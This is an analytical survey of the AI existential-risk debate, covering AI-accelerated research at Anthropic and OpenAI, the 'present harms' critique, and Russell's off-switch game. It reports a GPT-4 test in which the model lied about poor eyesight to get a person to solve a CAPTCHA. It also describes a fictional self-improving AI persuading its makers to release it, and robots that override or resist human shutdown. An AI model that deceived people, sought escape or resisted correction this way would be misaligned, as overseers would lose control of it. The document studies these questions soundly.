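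The claims overlap in places. In a passage from his 2024 book quoted by the legal website JD Supra, Kurzweil predicts a "sudden explosion of knowledge" once AI matches the best experts in every field. Bostrom also expected machines to pass human level quickly. But any one of the claims could be true without the others. If chips stopped getting cheaper, machines might still improve one another's software. An AI whose intelligence grew explosively might have good goals. And people could build a dangerous machine themselves over decades, without an intelligence explosion.

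The fast-thinking dog and the gap between hardware and software are therefore objections to Kurzweil's claim, while diminishing returns and the difficulty of self-improvement are objections to Good's. If the objections hold, a sudden takeover is less likely, but they don't show that a machine's goals would be any better.

Walsh is the clearest example of the difference. In the same paper he predicts that machines will exceed human intelligence in "just 30 or 40 years". His later book *2062* is named after the year by which AI experts he surveyed expected machines to match us. He thus accepts the most disputed step in the argument for existential risk. Yet he says Bostrom "has predicted a technological singularity", and concludes that without one the effects of AI may be less dramatic than the pessimists fear. That would answer a pessimist whose whole case was the speed of the change, but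 to answer Bostrom, Walsh needs his separate argument that machines like Watson have no desires.

Among the popular books, Ganascia's *Le Mythe de la Singularité* most thoroughly conflates the singularity with warnings about AI risk. He treats Stephen Hawking's and Bostrom's warnings as part of the singularity story, then attacks that story largely for extrapolating Moore's law. Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, names both Kurzweil and Bostrom as promoters of the myth that superhuman machines are inevitable. His argument about guessing explanations does at least address whether machines can become generally intelligent, which matters to both men. Boden divides people into singularity believers and sceptics, which puts Kurzweil and Bostrom on the same side although Kurzweil hopes for what Bostrom fears. She also thought that the apocalyptic visions, though mistaken, had usefully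 alerted people to real dangers from AI.

Wooldridge merges at least two of the claims. The reader's note recommends his book as an antidote to "Raymond Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom et al". The *Terminator* plot he described to Bi, in which machines improve themselves, is Good's idea. The slow progress of software is an objection to that idea only if machines cannot help write the software.

Bi also suggested to Wooldridge that the fear of AI resembled the apocalyptic movements of Christian history, and Wooldridge agreed. Bi added that a religious motive does not make a belief false. The comparison fits Kurzweil better than Bostrom. According to TIME, Kurzweil reportedly takes 80 pills a day, hoping to live long enough for technology to save him from death.

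### Does AI speed up AI research?

Researchers can now test part of Good's claim. If machines that help to design machines speed up progress, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build them. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

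METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's main measure was an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

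METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. This is a problem for the sceptics who said that hardware would improve quickly and software slowly, because at Anthropic it was the research that had sped up.

This evidence also counts against Walsh's argument about self-improvement, but less strongly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". People were still applying their own intelligence to the problem, with a great deal of assistance from AI.

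Readers have good reason to be cautious about the numbers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the report alarming but grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace; the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

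A new method can speed up progress for a while without any machine having improved itself, and this may also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but it seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

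OpenAI has published more about its own research, in two reports with the same main title. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how much its AI agents were working. Until June, the agents ran for fewer workdays than people in the research organisation worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

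In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". It estimated that agents were completing, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Performance varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79 per cent success rate at monitoring training runs and a 75 per cent failure rate at complex programming for inference (running finished models).

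A success rate of 46 per cent does not mean that AI does 46 per cent of the research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the ones they keep may be the ones that delay everything else. Suppose AI does four-fifths of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the other 20 days would limit research to five times its original speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and names the supply of computing power as another. This limit is a version of Walsh's diminishing returns, though it rises whenever AI learns to do one of the remaining tasks.

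In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. One common measure of AI ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Extrapolating from test scores, Naam gets 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability for the best models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, and that real research is messier. He could not check whether Anthropic was further ahead, because it had not published comparable data. METR accepts part of the criticism. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

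Even if research were reliably shown to run at twice its old speed, that would not amount to an intelligence explosion. At a constant double speed, progress is faster but steady, and ten years' worth takes five. An explosion requires the speed to keep rising as the machines improve. If the speed rises in proportion to their ability, ability grows exponentially. If it rises with the square of their ability, ability follows the curve 1/(1 − t), which Walsh mentions because it becomes infinite at a definite time, t = 1. No real machine would reach that point, but change would be extremely rapid in the years before the limits took hold.

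Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team working without AI. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If Walsh is right about diminishing returns, one will appear, and the speed-up should level off as the easy tasks run out. METR should instead find a much larger speed-up at its next assessment if Cotra's extrapolation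 is right.

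## The view that present harms matter more

The authors discussed so far look for a mistake in the argument for existential risk, such as assuming an ability that machines lack or being confused about their goals. Another group objects mainly to how much people talk about the argument. They say that AI already hurts people, and that the victims get too little help partly because of stories about extinction.

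Their case combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that present harms are more certain than extinction. The second is that attention and money are limited, so worry about extinction diverts both from present harms. The third is that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products seem impressive or helps them shape regulation.

### Five books and the harms in them

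Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University who began as a computer scientist, published *Artificial Unintelligence* in 2018. She coined the word "technochauvinism" for the assumption that a technological solution is better than any other. One of her main examples is a shortage of textbooks in Philadelphia's public schools. In *Investigating AI*, a later commentary on her own work, Broussard (2025) recalls building a program to find out whether each school had the books its pupils needed for the state's compulsory tests, and what the missing ones would cost. AI did not cause the shortage, but she used it to argue that the right tool is sometimes a computer and sometimes a book.

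Broussard's book gives little space to existential risk. After explaining how software recommends songs, she adds that this "shouldn't make anyone think that the machines are going to rise up". In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Vo (2023) asked about it in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, Broussard wanted to talk instead about harms to real people, and mentioned an algorithm in Rotterdam that was supposed to detect welfare fraud. By her account, it only picked out recent immigrants, who probably needed the benefits badly.

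Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) is about the minerals, labour and data that go into AI systems. One example is a collection of American mugshots that a government agency gave to researchers for testing face-recognition software. The pictures show people, now dead, whom the police had arrested more than once, and nobody had asked their permission. In a 2016 article in *Nature*, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. In her book she argues that utopian and apocalyptic stories about superintelligence both imagine AI as an independent force and leave out the institutions that control it.

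In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor most strongly criticize software that companies sell as a way to predict what will happen to individuals. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the health-records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue directly against the usual case for existential risk, so their view does not depend on the distraction argument.

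The angriest version of this view is in *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They open with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring catastrophe. The answers ran from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna reply that for some people in Detroit the probability is already very high. In February 2023, police there arrested Porcha Woodruff because a face-recognition system had matched her picture to footage of a car thief. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the thief was not visibly pregnant. The police held her for eleven hours, and she began having contractions in custody. Woodruff is Black, as are most people known to have been falsely matched in this way.

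Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science journalist, challenges claims about space colonies and eternal life as well as AI in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Among present harms, global warming concerns him most, and he thinks technology leaders dismiss it by promising that a superintelligence will fix it. Farrell (2025), reviewing the book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, compares the hope for AGI to alchemy, on which the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money.

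Better machines would prevent only some of these harms. A more accurate face-recognition system would have spared Woodruff, but it would also help the police track everybody else. More accurate software would not have provided money for textbooks. The Detroit case has something in common with the fears that Bender and Hanna mock, because the police let a system they had not properly checked decide something important.

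### Harms we can already count

Nobody seriously disputes that present harms are more certain than human extinction, since harms such as Woodruff's arrest have already happened. Bender and Hanna go further and say that estimates of p(doom) are "based in fantasy rather than data". The science writer Philip Ball made the same complaint in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that the figure "seems plucked out of thin air".

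Still, deciding what to guard against depends on more than certainty. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had been aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true rate was about one in 100. Price suggests the safety record of commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit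 on the risk we should accept for the whole species.

This seems right as a rule, but applying it requires an estimate of the probability, and the critics say there isn't one. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people managing risks usually have to work with rough expert judgments. But the Thiokol engineers had designed the rocket whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet built the machine that Hubinger fears, and Price grants that the link is less direct. An AI researcher's guess of 10 per cent is therefore much weaker evidence than the engineers' warning. Still, unless the guess is almost useless as evidence, nobody can be confident that the true figure is below one in 10 million.

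The rule also doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get, because that depends on what the attention would achieve. A city that stops using a faulty fraud detector knows what that will achieve, but someone who studied the control of superintelligence in 2019 could not be sure of achieving anything. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, complained that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about "algorithmic injustice". She agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed "a few". Russell had ended one chapter by quoting a call to get "a couple of bright people" started on the problem, so at that point the two differed little on how many people should work on it.

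### Does one worry crowd out another?

In a March 2025 interview, Wooldridge complained to Bi that whenever the takeover story comes up in serious debate about AI, it tends to "suck all the oxygen out of the room", a phrase he credited to a colleague. He also thought the debate had become "slightly hysterical" after ChatGPT but had since calmed down. He has taken part in many such discussions, so his complaint is evidence of how participants spend their time, but it doesn't show what the public fears.

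Schumer asked his question about p(doom) at a forum whose announced subject was long-term risk and doomsday scenarios. It was the eighth in a series, and he had already held separate forums on jobs, elections and privacy. The question therefore seems a weaker example of the problem than it first appears, even though it came from one of the most powerful people in Congress.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk crowds out people's concern about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could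 not choose them to fit the results.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

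If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
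|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
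| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and six of the seven estimates rose slightly. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

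The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. Distraction would produce this effect, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and did not replicate it. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the second experiment's fall of 0.42.

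These experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence against Wooldridge's version. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also raise their ratings of every risk, while an editor with one front page or a ministry with one budget has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title, saying that long-term discussion was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". She is not a partisan of the existential-risk side, either. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes her result but objects that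 she announced it with the phrase "sci-fi doom".

Swoboda and colleagues looked at the distraction argument as it applies to institutions. They reconstructed it from newspapers and blogs as a claim that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms through four effects. Such talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, let companies turn the conversation towards the future, and make politicians legislate for machines that don't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

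Swoboda and colleagues judged the argument "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they are also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where their influence doesn't depend on claims about extinction. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. They also relied on Grunewald (2023), *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, for evidence that searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, had held steady or grown.

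Most of this evidence shows that attention to present harms did not fall, but the trends can't rule out that it might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction. As an example of a real trade-off, they note that cleaning bias and abuse out of training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about existential ones. They are not disinterested, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Their strongest point, which doesn't depend on trusting them, is that the people who make the distraction argument have offered very little evidence that the displacement occurs.

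Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that warning about extinction is a poor way to get public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

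An author who argues only that talk about extinction is a distraction has not given a reason to think that AI is safe, even if every hour of that talk takes an hour away from work on wrongful arrests. News about plane crashes may distract people from road deaths, but the distraction is not evidence of how safe planes are. The distraction claim is about how people should divide their time, and to decide that they also need to know how large the risk of extinction is.

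### Who gains from talk of extinction

The calm that Wooldridge noticed did not last. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Several magazines soon replied that such warnings serve the companies' interests. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interpreted them as insiders' way of saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while executives get rich.

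The reasoning is that a machine able to end the world must be very powerful, and powerful machines attract investors. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives a possible example from OpenAI's 2023 safety document on GPT-4. In a test, the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep bots out. OpenAI's account left out the testers' prompts and interventions, which made the model look more independent than it was. Quanta Magazine's criticism of the document is fair, but its suggestion that OpenAI left these details out because frightening stories are free advertising is only a guess.

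Bender and Hanna allow that some people who sell AI believe their own marketing, but think what matters is that it sells. Ball also thinks that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. Allowing for sincerity is sensible, because a cynical sales pitch would not explain why Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, or why Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. But a claim about the effects of the warnings, rather than the motives behind them, needs evidence of those effects, such as investors who put in more money because of a warning. Jacobin observes that the warnings have not hurt business, but that does not show that they help it.

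The claim about regulation is harder to assess. *Nature*'s editorial said that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". This seems odd, since most industries under threat of regulation play down their dangers, as tobacco companies did. Swoboda and colleagues think that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid new laws. The Californian bill that Newsom vetoed is a useful test because it dealt with catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, but they should have welcomed it if they wanted lawmakers to focus on catastrophe and leave their current products alone. Their opposition is also consistent with a reply that a critic could make, that companies want alarm without binding rules because alarm makes their advice seem indispensable and the lack of rules leaves them free to ignore it.

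AI companies respond that they are only warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is a priority, according to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. But it is strange to call that future inevitable when they are spending billions of dollars to bring it about.

Ball developed his criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the magazine *Prospect* in October 2026. He was struck that a junior researcher's resignation could set off a political scramble when the researcher had said nothing new. He blames journalists and politicians who assume that the people making the technology must know best. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and has presented technical progress as something like a law of nature. People who accept both ideas will leave decisions about AI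 to the industry. He writes that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not "the numbers or probabilities".

Ball is right that building chatbots does not make anyone an expert on the end of civilisation, and that interviewers should ask where a figure like 10 per cent comes from. He is less convincing about the origin of the story, which the essay's subtitle describes as "imposed by the AI industry itself". His own brief history of it includes Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom ran an AI company, and Good was writing about an intelligence explosion in 1965, so the industry may have spread the idea but did not invent it. Showing that the industry promotes the story also does not show that its estimates are wrong, because the chance of extinction does not depend on who describes it.

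Ball's complaint about language is more useful. In his September article he objected to reports that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the company whose precautions had failed. One can accept this and still worry about the model. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published the same week, drew the opposite lesson from the recent news and told readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". Ball considers the fear a fantasy, but he also wants urgent legislation, against fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright. They disagree about what the laws should be for, but a rule that held companies responsible for what their systems do would suit them both.

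## The view that catastrophic risk is real

Several popular authors accept most or all of the argument for existential risk. They include Barrat, Tegmark, Russell, Christian, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London who published *The Technological Singularity* in 2015. They disagree about how likely a disaster is and what to do about it, but none of them expects machines to hate us.

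| Author | Confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Barrat, 2013 | Extinction is likely without very careful preparation | Says little about remedies |
| Shanahan, 2015 | The chance is slim but the stakes are enormous | Think through the good and bad outcomes in advance |
| Tegmark, 2017 | The outcome depends on what people do | Safety research before superintelligence arrives |
| Russell, 2019 | Catastrophe is a real danger if the field keeps building machines with fixed objectives | Machines that stay uncertain about what people want |
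| Christian, 2020 | Serious, with no probability given | Treat today's failures and future dangers as one problem |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | A worldwide halt |

### Barrat, Shanahan and Tegmark

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* opens with the Busy Child, an imaginary program that rewrites itself on a supercomputer. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 per cent more intelligent, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. Its makers have cut it off from the internet. It can't achieve its goals if they switch it off, so it tries to persuade them to let it out. Barrat compares its position to waking up in a prison guarded by mice, where you could promise the guards cheese, or protection from the AI that the cats are surely building.

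The arithmetic is correct. Growth of 3 per cent per rewrite multiplies intelligence by a thousand after about 234 rewrites, which would take two days at one rewrite every 12 minutes. But this assumes that the last improvement is as easy as the first, which Walsh denied. If each gain were just 1 per cent smaller than the one before (3 per cent, then 2.97 per cent, and so on), the program would never exceed about 20 times its starting intelligence. That might still be enough to outwit its guards, but the story shows how much a dramatic scenario can depend on one assumption.

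Barrat warns readers not to assume that a superintelligence would be homicidal or that it would love us. It could harm us without hating us, just as people plough up the homes of field mice without hating them. He concludes that extinction is "likely if we do not begin preparing very, very carefully now".

Barrat also discovered that Good, who had proposed the intelligence explosion as a hope, came to fear it. Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In the extract *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, aged 82, for an award. By then Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

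Barrat says little about remedies in the book. Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a favourable review by an unpaid adviser to MIRI, counted about half a chapter on what anyone could do. Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* criticises Barrat, Kurzweil and Bostrom for hardly discussing earlier technologies that people expected to end the world, such as nuclear weapons, where deliberate cooperation and safeguards helped to prevent the worst. Barrat has not become more hopeful. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Intelligence Explosion*, he writes in his later book that humankind is "on a knife's edge".

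Shanahan is calmer. *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (Perkowitz, 2016) describes one of his routes to human-level AI, which is to copy a brain. Neurons receive electrical pulses and send out others, and Shanahan thought electronic parts could do the same. Computers of the time could already simulate the 70 million neurons of a mouse, but still needed a complete map of how they connect. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. Shanahan expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI "almost inevitably", partly because a machine doesn't sleep and its signals travel much faster than a brain's.

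How such a machine behaved would depend on its construction and on its reward function, the measure of success it is built to maximise. In a passage quoted in Tech-Human's *The Technological Singularity*, Shanahan imagines adjusting the reward function of a brain-like machine to produce a "willing intellectual slave". He thus treats a machine's motives as something engineers choose, and the danger as their choosing badly. According to Perkowitz, Shanahan thinks AI is unlikely to turn monstrous, but that the possibility is worth considering because so much is at stake. Shanahan describes what might happen without predicting that it will, and Perkowitz found little reason in the book to expect superintelligence within our lifetime.

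Tegmark expresses the shared worry in the Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI Aligning Goals* (2017), an extract from *Life 3.0*, where he writes that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". His example is people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, though they have nothing against ants. He divides the problem of giving a machine our goals into getting it to learn them, adopt them and keep them as it becomes more intelligent. He thinks the machine may have to adopt them quickly, before it is too clever to let us change it.

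Yet Tegmark calls himself a mindful optimist. According to Cosmic Log's *A user's guide to the superintelligent AI of the future* (2017), he thinks AI could make life dramatically better, but only with safety measures that nobody had yet developed. Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* describes him as more hopeful than Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk. His optimism depends on people preparing, so it is compatible with Barrat's pessimism, which is about what he expects to happen if they don't.

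### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell thinks AI researchers have been building the wrong kind of machine. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He considers this "simply bad engineering", because nobody can write down everything people care about.

Russell's main present-day example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which its makers built to get clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like or by changing them so that their clicks are more predictable. Russell believes it learned to do the latter, with disastrous results for democracy. Slate Star Codex questions those results, citing studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers. The example is therefore more useful as an explanation of how a wrong objective could do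 harm than as evidence that this one did.

Normally a better machine is a better product. A made-up calculation shows why that can stop being true when the objective is wrong. Suppose the software can push people towards more extreme material with strength x. The push earns x points in clicks, which the software counts, and does x²/10 points of damage to people's lives, which it doesn't. Its real value to people is

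x − x²/10

A weak program that can reach only x = 4 does 2.4 points of good. A more capable one that reaches 8 does 1.6 points of good, and a very powerful one that reaches 20 does 20 points of harm. The objective was wrong from the start, but nobody had much reason to notice while the program was weak. A chess program, by contrast, can improve forever without hurting anyone if it can affect only the board. Greater ability becomes dangerous when a machine can affect things its objective leaves out, and a superintelligence could affect nearly everything.

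Russell also answers several people who dismissed the danger. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas people are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He says a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what people would breathe. The writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, but this does not give them power over us.

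He cites the history of nuclear power in reply to those who say that warnings endanger the benefits of AI. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Other things also affected the industry, but he is right that accidents can deprive people of a technology's benefits.

### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* has three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers call this an assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that the person and the robot share aims, but only the person knows what they are.

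Slate Star Codex gives the example of a robot that is told to make paperclips and starts to convert its owner's dog into them. The owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. A robot with a fixed objective would treat this as an obstacle, but Russell's robot would take it as evidence that it had misunderstood, and would hold still. It also couldn't succeed by forcing its owner to say "thank you" all day, because the thanks are only a clue to what the owner wants.

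Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, expressed this idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through a numerical example from Russell's book. Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book his owner, Harriet, into an expensive hotel. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Doing nothing is worth 0.

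- If Robbie books without asking, the expected value is the midpoint of the range, 10.
- If he switches himself off, it is 0.
- If he proposes the hotel and waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet likes it, and then it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

So Robbie waits, which gains him 8 points on average because Harriet prevents the losses from a bad hotel. There is a 40 per cent chance of such a hotel, and it would be worth −20 on average. He leaves the switch alone because Harriet knows something he needs to know, not because he has an instinct to obey or fears punishment.

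Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in their game, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives if the person decides rationally, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Robbie thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking gives 40 and waiting gives 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If he is certain it is worth 40, he gains nothing by waiting, like the robot that must fetch the coffee.

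### When people make mistakes

Now suppose that Harriet sometimes gives the wrong answer, with probability e whether or not she would like the hotel. She might mishear the question or not know her own mind. In the first example, Robbie loses some of the 18 points from good hotels and suffers some of the 8 points of losses from bad ones, so waiting is worth 18 − 26e. Booking without asking is still worth 10. The same calculation for the other cases gives these results:

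| Robbie's belief about the hotel's value | Book without asking | Wait, if Harriet is never wrong | Error rate above which he stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31 per cent |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2 per cent |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The uncertain robot tolerates a careless owner, but the confident one overrides an owner who is right 98 times in 100. Neth calculated that the confident robot accepts an error rate of only 1.2 per cent, and noted that a still more confident robot would tolerate even fewer mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may still not be enough to ensure that it does.

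Sometimes we would want a robot to ignore us. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They recommend giving the robot exactly as much uncertainty as the facts justify.

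Neth's criticism is most damaging here. Russell wanted uncertain machines because nobody can write down the right objective. But if the robot's initial beliefs determine whether it defers, somebody has to get those beliefs right instead, and that may be just as hard. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident that people would accept this, and aware that people sometimes misreport what they want, might go ahead without asking.

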